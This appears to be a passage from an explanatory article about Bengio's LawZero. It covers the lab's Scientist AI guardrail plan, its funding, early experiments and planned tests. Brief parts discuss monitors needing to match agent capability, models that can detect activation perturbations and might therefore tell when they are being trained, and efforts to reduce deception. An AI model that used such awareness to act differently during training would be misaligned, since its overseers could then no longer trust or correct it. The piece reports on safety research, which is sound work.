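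Time may be the more serious problem. Wiblin reports the criticism that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and is so expensive to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. In April 2026 Bengio said the engineering had to speed up over the next year or two. If METR's trend continued for two years, agents would be completing tasks about 100 times as long as they do now. A guardrail that needs to be nearly as capable as the agent it monitors would have to improve at a similar pace.

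### Money and results so far

LawZero has much more funding than it did a year ago. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it had raised US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026). In September the Canadian and German governments promised up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

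Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would be enough to show that the idea works, but training a full-sized model from scratch would take billions. He hopes a successful demonstration would persuade companies or governments to pay for it. Government money gives LawZero some protection from the market, since it doesn't have to sell a product now to keep funding its research.

The results are still almost entirely theoretical. LawZero's list of research includes one set of experiments, which used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often answer perfectly. A model that can detect such changes might be able to tell when it is being trained, which matters for safety, but the experiments don't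 test Scientist AI. LawZero hasn't yet published a complete method for labeling the data, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio described two experiments that would help settle whether safety trades off against usefulness. In one, LawZero would train a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain a larger existing model with the new objective to see whether deception fell and whether ability fell too. The larger model would be closer to something people could use, but the mathematical argument applies only to models trained from scratch.

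The loss of ability may be hard to measure. LawZero has found that most freely available models score lower after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the standard tests. If a model's score falls from 80 to 74 after retraining, but would have fallen to 75 after the same length of training on ordinary text, the new objective accounts for only one of the six points lost. LawZero would need that comparison to determine how much its kind of safety reduces ability.
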